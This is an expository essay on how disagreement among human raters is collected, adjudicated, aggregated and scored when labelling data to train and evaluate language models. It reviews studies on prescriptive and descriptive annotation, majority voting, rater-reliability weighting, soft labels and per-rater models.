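Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave the two approaches their names. In prescriptive rating, the developer writes one belief into the guidelines and raters apply it, whether or not they hold it themselves. In descriptive rating, the developer asks for the raters' own beliefs and treats the labels as a survey. For the remedy, the instructions might read:

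- Prescriptive: "Mark the claim as verified only if at least one controlled trial has confirmed it. Ignore all other evidence, even if it convinces you."
- Descriptive: "Do you personally consider this claim verified?"

The first instruction would hide the split between the ten raters, and the second would record it.

Röttger and colleagues tested the approaches on 200 Twitter posts, with 60 raters randomly split into three groups of 20. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to answer "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech.

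On average, two raters in the descriptive group gave a post the same label 73.9 per cent of the time. One label was much more common than the other, so raters labelling at random in the same proportions would still have agreed about 67 per cent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It equals (P − C)/(1 − C), where P is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. For the descriptive group, kappa is (0.739 − 0.674)/(1 − 0.674), or about 0.20. The prescriptive group agreed 93.7 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The control group agreed 72.5 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.15, and its members disagreed about much the same posts as the descriptive group.

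So even when a question sounds as if it has one right answer, raters seem to fall back on their own views unless the guidelines are detailed. If the developer asked "Is this claim verified?" without defining "verified", the ten raters would split six to four, just as they do on the descriptive question, but the developer couldn't tell whether the four had expressed an opinion or misapplied a rule. Röttger and colleagues think that most language datasets fall in this middle ground and serve neither purpose well. The usual preference comparison probably does too when the developer asks which of two answers is better without explaining how to weigh accuracy against tone or length.

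Prescriptive rating suits cases when somebody has already decided what the model should do, such as a social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy. Disagreement then means that either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the developer can fix both. The rule is also written down, so the four raters who accept long practice can see what overruled them and object to it. But no guideline foresees every case. Under the instruction above, a remedy with one small favourable trial and five large unfavourable ones would count as verified, which the instruction's author presumably didn't intend.

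Descriptive rating suits a developer who wants to know what people believe, how many of them would accept a given answer, or whether a question is contested. It doesn't identify a single behaviour to train. It also needs many more raters, and the developer must have a reason for choosing the population they come from. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. They mention a study with 641 raters that covered only 15 items.

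A small panel of raters can misrepresent the majority view of the population it is drawn from. Suppose 60 per cent of a population accept only controlled trials as evidence. A random panel of three will have a majority for the opposite view 35 per cent of the time. A panel of ten will have one 17 per cent of the time and will tie another 20 per cent. With 101 raters, the risk of a majority for the opposite view falls to about 2 per cent.

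A developer can use both approaches, first running a descriptive round on a sample of items and then writing a rule. Whoever writes the rule would know from that round which raters' judgments it overrides.

### Settling disputes by discussion

When raters have split and the developer still wants a single label, a common solution is adjudication. It generally has four steps:

1. Each rater labels every item alone.
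2. The raters compare their labels and explain their reasons for the ones they dispute.
3. Each rater keeps or changes their label.
4. If a dispute remains, somebody rules on it, or the team records that it could not agree.

Teams settle disagreements in different ways. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), each rater reviewed the majority labels and flagged those they rejected. Groups who shared a language then discussed the flagged samples, starting with the person who had objected. They usually reached agreement. When they didn't, they used the label "No consensus", which was separate from "Cannot say", the label for samples that everyone agreed were impossible to judge. Other projects leave the last step to a specialist. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), skilled raters, often experts in the field, may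 check a whole dataset item by item. This is slow and expensive, but it breaks ties and catches errors.

The ten raters split six to four in the first step, and in the second they argue over whether the practitioners' records count as evidence. Somebody may change sides, but nobody learns anything new about the remedy. If they still disagree, the ruling will depend on the adjudicator's own standard. A trial statistician will probably reject the records as evidence, while a traditional practitioner will probably accept them. Adjudication works well for slips and misreadings, because one rater can show another the line she overlooked, but in a dispute about standards it mostly transfers the choice from ten people to one.

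Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021) argue in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution* that, unless researchers are deliberately collecting different viewpoints, disagreement shows that someone designed or described the task badly, and that a dataset meant as ground truth should have complete agreement. They reason that people always judge by some standard. If researchers ask whether two words are similar, one rater may count only synonyms such as "mug" and "cup", while another also counts members of one category, such as "car" and "bicycle". Neither has made a mistake, but their labels are not comparable until they agree on what "similar" means. Throwing out the disputed items doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves open what a model should do with such items, and the same unclear instruction may have affected labels on which the raters happened to agree.

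Their procedure therefore starts with definitions, which the raters must accept before they label anything. When raters later disagree, the team finds the cause of each disagreement, amends the guidelines where necessary, and rates again, sometimes including items nobody disputed.

Two small teams of academics tried it. One scored passages by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine for evidence of his views on knowledge, and its kappa rose from about 0.65 to 1. The other checked the methods of articles in a journal on the history of philosophy, but hadn't defined "wide-scope claim" beforehand. Its kappa was about 0.45 on the two questions that used the term and 0.71 on the task as a whole. That team traced 62 per cent of its disagreements to raters who had been inconsistent with themselves, 21 per cent to unclear instructions, 10 per cent to differences in expertise and 7 per cent to simple mistakes.

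This is decent evidence that colleagues with similar training can avoid most of their disagreements. It is weaker evidence that the labels they agree on are right. The procedure finishes only when everyone agrees, so the final kappa has to be 1 and can't count as a result. Oortwijn and colleagues also concede that crowdsourcing platforms, where many raters of AI answers work, are badly suited to this kind of discussion.

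Their advice does suggest a better way to ask about the remedy. The team could replace "Is the claim verified?" with two questions: "Have controlled trials confirmed the effect?" and "Have practitioners used the remedy for generations and kept records?" All ten raters would answer no to the first and yes to the second, and nobody would have to give way. Someone would still have to decide what the model should say when a user simply asks whether the remedy works, but they would have accurate labels to work from.

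Seeking consensus through discussion may silence the minority without persuading it. To reduce this risk, Oortwijn and colleagues want raters to score independently first. They also warn against appointing a "dictator" who settles stubborn disputes by decree or by counting votes, because that hides the fault in the task. But a group can pressure its members even without a dictator. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud, and roughly a third of their answers followed the group, although the right answer was plain. A rater discussing medical evidence has more reason to doubt her own judgment, because the right answer is less obvious.

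Paid raters may also worry about their income. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes workers who give the answers they think the client wants because honest disagreement could cost them money. The review is mainly about how projects select raters and merge separate labels, so it supports the objection only indirectly. An easy precaution is to publish the raters' first labels together with the final ones, as *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* recommends for other reasons. Readers could then see if, for example, four raters said yes before the meeting and none did afterwards, and ask why.

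### Agreement and accuracy

Reliability is how closely repeated ratings agree, whether they come from different raters or from one rater at different times. Validity is how well a label records what it is supposed to record. Kappa and similar statistics measure only reliability. If a developer told ten raters to count a treatment as verified whenever doctors had used it for at least a century, the raters would all agree that bloodletting is a verified treatment for fever. Likewise, the kappa of 0.78 in the hate-speech experiment shows that raters applied the guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines define hate speech well.

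Descriptive labels can also be valid when raters disagree, because each label only has to record what its rater really thinks. Asking the same raters again some weeks later is a better check on these labels than measuring agreement between raters.

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found raters making the same error in practice. They collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers marked each section of an answer for factual errors. The study analysed 1,741 sections that made some claim. The raters were unanimous on 77 per cent of them, and in all but six of those they found no error.

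Cecil and Freedman then selected 834 sections that showed some sign of an error. The raters had disagreed about 402 of them, and another 389 had been flagged only by GPT-5, a language model. Most of the others contained an error that the researchers had tried to plant and everyone had missed. New adjudicators with medical expertise reviewed all 834. On average, in 70 per cent of the comparisons between a first rater and an expert, the expert found an error in a section the rater had passed. The reverse happened in under 3 per cent. The experts cleared only about 130 sections, so they must have found errors in at least 290 or so of the 424 that no first rater had flagged. These figures show that a unanimous "no error" can be very unreliable, but they don't measure how often chatbots are wrong, because the researchers chose the sections for being suspicious.

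The experts were fallible too. Two of them independently judged 114 of the sections and agreed on 81 per cent, but they would have agreed on about 80 per cent by chance, because both found errors in almost every section.

The study also compared two verification standards. The medical experts relied on their training and judgment, while a separate group of fact-checkers compared each section with published sources. The two kinds of adjudicator gave different verdicts on 27 per cent of the sections. Much or all of that gap could have arisen even if everyone had used the same standard, because pairs of fact-checkers disagreed on 33 per cent of the sections that two of them saw, and pairs of medical experts on 19 per cent. Cecil and Freedman therefore treat the adjudicators' verdicts as another perspective on the data rather than as the final truth.

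### When different groups train the model

Changing the raters changes the labels but could still have a negligible effect on the finished model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for hiring research participants. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness on five-point scales, which gave 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 pairs of prompts and answers all concerned gender. An uncensored model wrote the answers, and was sometimes instructed, for example, to reply as a believer in patriarchy. Each answer had 3.1 raters on average, and in 85 per cent of cases they did not all choose the same point on the scale.

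On average, men rated the answers "18% less toxic" than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 per cent higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher on the same measure than White participants did. (The abstract gives the figure for conservatives as 27.9 per cent, which is the result for sensitivity in the detailed tables.) People in their fifties found the answers less helpful than the youngest participants did. Participants in Germany and the United States did not differ significantly on any of the five ratings.

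These percentages are differences in odds, so the differences in probability are smaller. If half of the women rated an answer at or above a certain level of toxicity, about 45 per cent of comparable men would do so. The differences are probably real. Ali and colleagues tested 70 such effects and found seven that would each arise by chance at most about one time in a hundred.

They then trained seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to make the higher-rated of two answers more probable. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. Toxicity scores were 0.035 lower after training on women's ratings than on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher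 after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

The last result may seem odd, because Black participants had seen more emotional awareness in the answers. Training on their ratings probably changed the models less because these participants already found many answers emotionally aware, and GPT-4o-mini probably applied a different threshold when it judged the results. The models trained on Black participants' ratings did worse by that threshold, but they might have done better if Black participants had been the judges.

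Raters within each group also often disagreed with one another. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group, where, as with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learns from women who often disagree, and it would be wrong to describe the result as the standard that women hold.

### Five ways of handling the disagreements

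Ali and colleagues also tested different ways of handling disagreements among the same raters. They built five training sets from the toxicity ratings and measured how much each one lowered a model's toxicity score compared with no training.

| Method | What goes into the training set | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every rater's rating | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean rating, rounded | −0.229 |
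| Majority | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Random | One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Consensus | Only answers that all raters rated alike | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting did (0.242/0.158 ≈ 1.53). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that including more people's views makes models safer.

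The table supports that conclusion only in part. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it also reduces the ratings for each answer to one number and erases any record of disagreement. Majority voting did hardly better than picking one rater at random, which isn't surprising with about three raters and a five-point scale. If three people rate an answer 2, 3 and 5, there is no majority, so one of those ratings is picked at random, while the average is about 3. The experiment seems to show that majority voting wastes information when very few raters use a scale with many points, but it is weak evidence about ten raters answering yes or no.

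The training sets probably differed in size as well. Ali and colleagues equalized the number of ratings when they compared groups, but they don't report doing so when they compared the five methods. They had 5,475 toxicity ratings. Using one label per answer reduces these to 1,761 training examples. If raters disagreed in about 85 per cent of cases, keeping only the answers on which they all agreed leaves about 260. Such a small training set could explain much of the poor result for consensus, but not why averaging beat majority voting, because both use one label for every answer. A fairer test would use the same number of training examples for each method.

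The results also depend on whose standard defines success. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to act as a fairness and safety researcher and given a definition of toxicity nearly identical to the one the raters had seen. Two human experts checked 50 answers, and their judgments matched the model's 85 per cent of the time on average. The scores therefore probably reflect what such experts call toxic, but this agreement doesn't show that conservatives, or men, or the participants as a whole would have scored the answers the same way. A method that comes first in this table has moved models furthest towards the experts' standard, which someone who thought that standard too strict could count as a loss.

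Lower toxicity also doesn't mean greater accuracy. To check their models' general ability, Ali and colleagues tested them on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For a model with 14 billion parameters, keeping all ratings raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and using only consensus lowered it by 5.5. For a model with one billion parameters, keeping all ratings lowered accuracy by 0.5 points and using only consensus raised it by 1.3. Such scattered results are to be expected, since nobody had trained the models on factual questions. They give no reason to think that keeping every rating would help a model answer the question about the remedy correctly.

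The choice of rating scale also had an effect. When Ali and colleagues converted the five-point ratings to "agree" or "disagree" and dropped the neutral ones, the reduction in toxicity shrank from 0.242 to 0.198. They converted the ratings after collecting them, so raters who had only two options from the start might have behaved differently.

### Who the raters are

How much a rater's background matters depends on the question. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which people differed sharply over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but everywhere considered support for mass murder very harmful. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) is more reassuring than Ali and colleagues' study. Its 550 participants chose between two courses of action in everyday scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. People of different nationalities, ages and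 genders chose the action showing a given trait at about the same rate. But these rates are averages, so two groups could have the same rate and still disagree about many individual scenarios.

Several projects have tried to recruit raters more widely. Xu and colleagues cite the DICES dataset, by Lora Aroyo and others (2023), which collects opinions on the safety of chatbot conversations from a deliberately varied group of raters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes two more. PRISM, which began at the University of Oxford, sought out people from underrepresented countries, and Meta's Community Alignment dataset drew on 15,000 people in five countries. Ali and colleagues report that, in the Meta project, the answers of 21 leading language models varied much less than the preferences of the people in those countries. If neither of two answers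 reflects what a rater wants, the rater can't express that preference by choosing between them, even on a perfectly representative panel.

Opening a panel to volunteers does not by itself make it representative. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes another project in which more than 13,000 people contributed material in 35 languages, but half of it was in English. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers borrow from survey research by defining the population they want to represent, setting quotas for groups within it, recording who the raters are, and giving more weight to groups that end up underrepresented.

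For questions of evidence, however, age and gender may be the wrong traits to sample by. A panel that fully matched the national population demographically could still contain no one who has run a clinical trial or practised traditional medicine. Someone who wants to know how people judge the remedy should recruit raters by training and standard of evidence, as Cecil and Freedman did with their medical experts and fact-checkers.

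Outsiders can rarely check how the major developers choose and train their raters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that many preference judgments come from a very small pool of people, some of them employees of the organisation building the model. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation for six model families from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The companies mostly explained the form of their preference ratings, but gave few details about how they selected and trained the raters or how the raters' backgrounds might have influenced the data. Xu and colleagues describe his findings more bluntly, writing that after 2022 the developers of the major models "virtually stopped reporting" on these matters.

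The survey ends with models from August 2025 and covers only what companies have published. Companies that don't describe their raters may still use a large and varied group, and some may well recruit carefully but keep the details private for commercial reasons. But without those details, outsiders can't tell whether raters who preferred one answer were following a rule or giving their own opinion.

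Fleisig and colleagues want developers to disclose which disagreements they ruled out in advance and to explain any decision to discard data. For the remedy, the disclosure would take two sentences: "Ten raters judged the claim under an instruction to count only controlled trials. Four of them would also have accepted long documented practice."

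## Turning conflicting labels into a training target

The developer now has six votes for "not verified" and four for "verified", and has to turn them into something a model can learn from. Some methods treat the four dissenting votes as mistakes. Others keep the split, and a few try to separate mistakes from real disagreements.

### Majority voting

The classic argument for majority voting is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong answer, and three raters each independently have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right one. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, more often than any one rater, and larger panels do better still.

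The theorem also works in reverse. If each rater is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time, and larger panels do even worse. This may explain why the first raters unanimously passed the chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis that medical experts rejected. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on rater disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn that non-experts may outnumber experts on complex tasks. Sometimes there is no majority, as must often have been the case in Ali and colleagues' experiment.

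Condorcet also assumed that raters make mistakes independently, so that one rater's error doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption fails when raters share a verification standard. Suppose a standard gives the right verdict on 80 per cent of claims, and each rater applies it correctly 90 per cent of the time. One rater alone is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If three such raters erred independently, their majority would be right 83 per cent of the time, and a large panel would almost never be wrong. But because they all use the same standard, adding raters corrects mistakes in applying it but not errors in the standard itself. A majority of three is therefore right only 78 per cent of the time, and no panel of any size can be right more than 80 per cent of the time.

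The six votes against the remedy are therefore not six separate pieces of evidence. If the developer hired sixty more raters who accept only controlled trials, the vote would be 66 to 4, and nobody would know any more about whether the remedy works.

### Weighting raters by reliability

Majority voting counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method weights raters by their reliability, which it estimates without knowing the right answers. Their example used anaesthetists' assessments of the same patients.

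Besides the hidden true label of each item, the model contains an error table for each rater. For two labels, a rater's table contains the probability that she says "verified" when the true label is "verified", and the probability that she says it when the true label is "not verified". The method then looks for the tables that make the observed labels most probable. For one item, that probability is

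Σ_z p(z) × Π_j p(y_j | z),

where z is a possible true label, p(z) is how common that label is, y_j is rater j's label, and p(y_j | z) comes from her error table. Neither the true labels nor the tables are known at the start, so the method estimates them in a loop:

1. Guess the true label of each item, usually from the raters' votes.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out each rater's error table from them.
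3. Use the tables to recalculate how probable each label is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The weights are simplest when there are two equally common labels and a rater is right with the same probability p whichever is true. Her vote for "verified" then multiplies the odds of "verified" by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so her vote has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). For a rater who is right 90 per cent of the time, the weight is ln 9, or about 2.20. For one who is right 60 per cent of the time, it is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Five such raters have a combined weight of 2.03, so the 90 per cent rater narrowly outweighs them, at odds of 9 to 7.6, but a sixth would reverse the result. A rater who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is right less often has a negative weight, so her vote counts towards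 the other label.

This works well when raters differ mainly in care or skill. It goes wrong when they differ in their standards, because a rater's accuracy is measured only by how often she agrees with the estimated labels. Suppose the ten raters judge 100 claims. On 80 of them, both standards of evidence lead to the same verdict. The other 20 are like the claim about the remedy, with long records of use but no confirming trials. Each rater slips on about one claim in 100.

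The loop starts from the votes, so it begins with "not verified" for nearly all of the 20 disputed claims. It then estimates that the six raters who accept only trials are 99 per cent accurate and the four who accept long practice are about 79 per cent accurate, although the four made no more slips than anyone else. Each of the six now has a weight of 4.6 and each of the four a weight of 1.35, so a vote of six to four becomes 27.6 to 5.4, or odds of about four billion to one that the remedy is "not verified".

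The opposite result would be equally self-consistent. If the loop started from the verdicts of the four, it would rate them 99 per cent accurate and the other six 79 per cent accurate, and the four would win by 18.4 to 8.1. The developer could compare how well the two solutions fit the labels, but the first would fit better only because more raters hold that standard. The full error tables would describe the four raters' standard quite well, as a tendency to call unverified claims verified, but the method can only treat this tendency as error.

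Careful raters differ like this in practice. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had nine people label YouTube comments in Arabic as sexist or not, with three native speakers for each of three dialects. They hid 450 comments with clear answers among the rest, and every rater got at least 95 per cent of these right. On comments they saw twice, raters repeated their first answer 93 per cent of the time on average. Yet of the three Moroccans, who all labelled the same comments, one called 33 per cent sexist and another 55 per cent. Bazaid and Zubiaga think the raters probably had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist, although they note that the hidden comments were clear cases and so could not test those thresholds.

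### Keeping the spread

A soft label is a training target that records the share of raters who chose each label. For the remedy it is 0.6 for "not verified" and 0.4 for "verified". During training, developers usually score the model's predictions with cross-entropy, which for this claim is

−(0.6 × ln q + 0.4 × ln(1 − q)),

where q is the probability that the model assigns to "not verified". The score is lowest, and so best, when q = 0.6. With the majority label as the target, the score would be −ln q, which keeps improving as q approaches 1. Training on majority labels therefore pushes the model towards certainty even on claims that split the raters.

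But a target of 0.6 is ambiguous. It could mean that every rater is 60 per cent sure that the claim is unverified, or that 60 per cent of raters are certain of it and the others are certain of the opposite. If the developer asks raters for probabilities and averages them, both groups produce 0.6. If she asks them to pick a label, the ten unsure raters would presumably all pick the likelier one, and the soft label would be 1.0, which hides their doubts. Unsure raters can also produce a split if their answers change from day to day. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters contradicted themselves about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks, so many soft labels probably reflect some of this inconsistency.

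Asking the same raters again helps to show whether they are unsure or are certain but disagree about what counts as evidence, because raters who are certain will repeat their answers. If they are all unsure, the model can fairly tell people that a claim is "probably not verified", but if they are certain, that summary wrongly implies that they have doubts.

Researchers often treat the share of raters who chose a label as interchangeable with the probability that the label is correct. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) tested models on TikTok posts from around a German state election. For questions that divided the raters, it used the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the true value. If three of five raters called a post intolerant, the best possible prediction was "60% intolerant". The Brier score is also common in weather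 forecasting, where a 60% forecast of rain is well calibrated if it rains on about 60 of every 100 such days. No later event shows whether a post was intolerant, so here the score measures only how well the model predicts the raters' votes.

The developer can avoid the ambiguity by predicting each rater's label separately. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran trained a model with a shared part that processes the text and a separate small output layer for each rater. For the remedy, six outputs would be "not verified" and four "verified", so the developer could see who disagreed with whom. If she needs a single answer, she can still take the majority. On seven yes-or-no labelling tasks, this approach predicted the majority label as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels alone. The spread of its outputs also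 tracked human disagreement more closely than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did.

Giving each rater a separate output requires many labels from each one. For larger pools, developers can represent each rater by a list of numbers that the model learns during training. Xu and Jurgens report that the most successful methods usually share some information among raters, so a person who has labelled only a few items is assumed to resemble the others until her own labels indicate otherwise. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters by how often they agree, which requires only an anonymous number for each person. In the remedy example, this method would probably separate the six raters from the four without anyone asking them about trials, but it wouldn't explain what distinguishes the groups.

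*Jury Learning* (Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, 2022) adds a step in which the developer chooses whose judgments count. A model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new item. The developer then specifies how many seats on a jury go to each kind of person. The program fills the seats with raters from the dataset, predicts their votes and combines them into a verdict. A jury with seven seats for people who accept only trials and five for people who also accept long practice would call the remedy "not verified". Swapping those numbers would change the verdict to "verified". When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to put together their own juries, these changed 14 per cent of the classifications.

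The advantage over majority voting is that the developer has to write down the jury's composition, so other people can criticise it. The method doesn't determine which composition is right, and the jurors' votes are only predictions. Xu and Jurgens warn that a model may produce a stereotype of a group's views when the group has few labels in the data or is defined too broadly. They also warn that evidence is mixed on whether demographic information improves predictions.

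### Separating errors from real differences

A model with a separate output for each rater also learns the raters' mistakes, and will imitate a careless rater as faithfully as a careful one. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tried to remove careless labels without removing the minority's views. Their model is based on Dawid and Skene's, but it assumes that each item has one true label for each group of raters, rather than one for everyone. On each item, a rater either gives her group's true label or "spams", meaning that she answers from her own habits, regardless of the item. The model estimates each group's true labels and each rater's competence, the probability that she isn't spamming.

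If the developer tells the program which raters accept long practice, the program should return "not verified" for one group and "verified" for the other, and count all ten raters as competent. If the developer groups the raters by age instead, and each age group contains both kinds of rater, some raters will look like spammers again. The program cannot find the right groups by itself, but Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could first group raters by their behaviour.

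Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on artificial data, for which they knew the right answers. They simulated 150 raters, 80 per cent in a majority group and 20 per cent in a minority group, and gave each of 500 items five labels. They then varied how often the groups disagreed and how often raters spammed. Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three related methods recovered the majority group's labels well, but did worse on the minority's labels as the groups disagreed more. NUTMEG recovered both, though it was less accurate for the minority. Its estimates of raters' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes one true label. Ivey and colleagues point out that a developer who relies on such a method could wrongly conclude that good raters are bad ones.

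Recovering a small group's labels takes far more data. With 30 per cent of raters in the minority, five labels per item were enough for NUTMEG to recover 92 per cent of the minority's labels. With 10 per cent in the minority, it would have needed more than fifteen.

The simulations show that NUTMEG works when its assumptions hold, because Ivey and colleagues generated the data from much the same assumptions. The other methods were also bound to fail on the minority, since they can return only one label per item. A second, harder test used real ratings of politeness and offensiveness. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how closely a trained model's predictions matched the labels of raters it had never seen. This divergence averages two distributions and measures how far each is from the average, so it is zero when they are identical. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's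 labels matched the unseen raters more closely than models trained on majority labels, on MACE's labels or on every rater's labels separately. Even majority voting generally did better than training on every rater separately, which suggests that removing noise can be worth some loss of information. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly, which Ivey and colleagues attribute to the lack of consistent differences between demographic groups in that data.

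Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, look for real differences between individuals instead of groups. They borrow from survey research, where statisticians have long separated a person's real opinion from errors in how she reports it. In their model, a label depends on five things:

- μ_j, the interpretation of item j that raters share
- δ_ij, rater i's own stable departure from that interpretation
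- β_j, the difficulty of the item
- ρ_i, the rater's general habits, such as strictness
- σ_ijt, passing lapses on occasion t, such as those caused by tiredness

The sum μ_j + δ_ij is rater i's "individual ground truth", the label she would give if nothing interfered. For the four raters who accept long practice as evidence, δ would be large on every claim that has a long record of use but no trials. A misclick would be part of σ.

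Separating these terms requires repeated judgments, which few datasets have. Chew and colleagues used a dataset in which four people had labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, and had explained each label. Two months later, the same four people reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. A label could then be counted as an error either because it differed from the consensus or because the rater who gave it later rejected it.

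The two definitions gave opposite results for ambiguous items. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others, though some of this difference arises because Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items partly from the pattern of labels. But the odds that raters would reject their own earlier label were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Raters seem to have stood by their readings of sentences that others read differently.

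Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this dataset better than a single shared truth, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. By their own test, individual truths should produce more variation between the people who wrote the labels, and between pairs of writers and reviewers, relative to the variation between items. They measured variances of 0.02 for writers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was between reviewers, which could mean only that some reviewers are stricter than others. All the estimates except the one for items come from just four people.

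They also concede that consistent disagreement doesn't prove that there are several truths. Two raters may agree because they use the same bad shortcut, or one camp may be specialists and the other novices. This issue divides people over the remedy. The δ term can show that the four raters mean what they say, but not whether they are right about the evidence.

### Scoring a model against a divided panel

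Researchers who want a model to learn from disagreement need a way to tell whether it has. Since 2021, a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements has given research teams the same disputed data and compared their results, but the choice of measure has been a problem throughout. The 2023 edition used cross-entropy and a conventional accuracy measure. One team's report, *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023), found that a model which predicted each rater's labels separately did no better on these measures than a simpler model. It argues that the measures captured only the overall level of disagreement, so they did not reward a model for predicting which rater held which view. The organisers' report, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), treats how best to evaluate models as an open problem.

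*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes how the next edition dropped cross-entropy and split the competition in two. The remedy example shows some of the problems with cross-entropy. A model that is certain the claim is unverified gets an infinitely bad score, because four raters chose a label to which it gave zero probability. Also, even a perfect prediction scores 0.67 instead of zero.

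In the first task, teams predicted the share of raters who would choose each label. For unordered categories, the organisers used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. For ordered scales, such as a rating of sarcasm from 1 to 6, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If every rater chose 5, predicting that they would all choose 4 gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, and predicting that they would all choose 1 gives a distance of 4, while the Manhattan distance is 2 in both cases.

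In the second task, teams predicted each rater's own label. The measure for categories was the error rate, the share of raters whose label the model got wrong. For ordered scales it was the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, divided by the length of the scale. The remedy example shows how much these measures can differ:

| What the model predicts | Majority label correct? | Manhattan distance | Error rate |
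|---|---|---|---|
| All ten raters say "not verified" | Yes | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The right six say "not verified" and the right four "verified" | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Six say "not verified" and four "verified", but it picks the wrong four | Yes | 0 | 0.8 |

Fifteen teams entered. A language model that received examples of each rater's earlier labels won both tasks overall. On an irony dataset with 506 raters and nine languages, it reached a Manhattan distance of 0.42, against 0.52 for a baseline that always predicted the most common split. Predicting individual raters' labels was harder. The winner got 28.9 per cent of them wrong, against 31.6 per cent for always guessing the more common label, and no other team did significantly better than that guess.

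Results were much better on two datasets in which the same four people had labelled every item. On one, the best system got 12 per cent of labels wrong, compared with about 35 per cent for guessing the most common label. The leading systems on these datasets had access to explanations the raters had written, which probably revealed much about their labels.

The three best teams overall predicted each rater's label first, then added up the predictions to get the share of raters choosing each label. This is decent evidence that modelling people separately helps even when the developer only wants to know how many will disagree. Examples of a rater's past labels helped the winning system a lot, but demographic details hardly did. Another team did find nationality and ethnicity useful. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge a serious limit of the competition. Every rater in the test data had also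 appeared in the training data, so it didn't test how well the systems would predict new raters' labels.

Bazaid and Zubiaga's study of Arabic comments compared three kinds of training on the same data: majority labels, soft labels and a separate output for each rater. The three raters disagreed on 34 per cent of the 6,731 comments. The kind of training hardly affected how well the models predicted the majority label. On the combined test set, the Manhattan distance (lower is better) averaged 0.50 with majority labels, 0.46 with soft labels and 0.45 with separate outputs. But the improvement over majority labels was statistically clear in only four of sixteen comparisons, and in another, soft labels did slightly worse.

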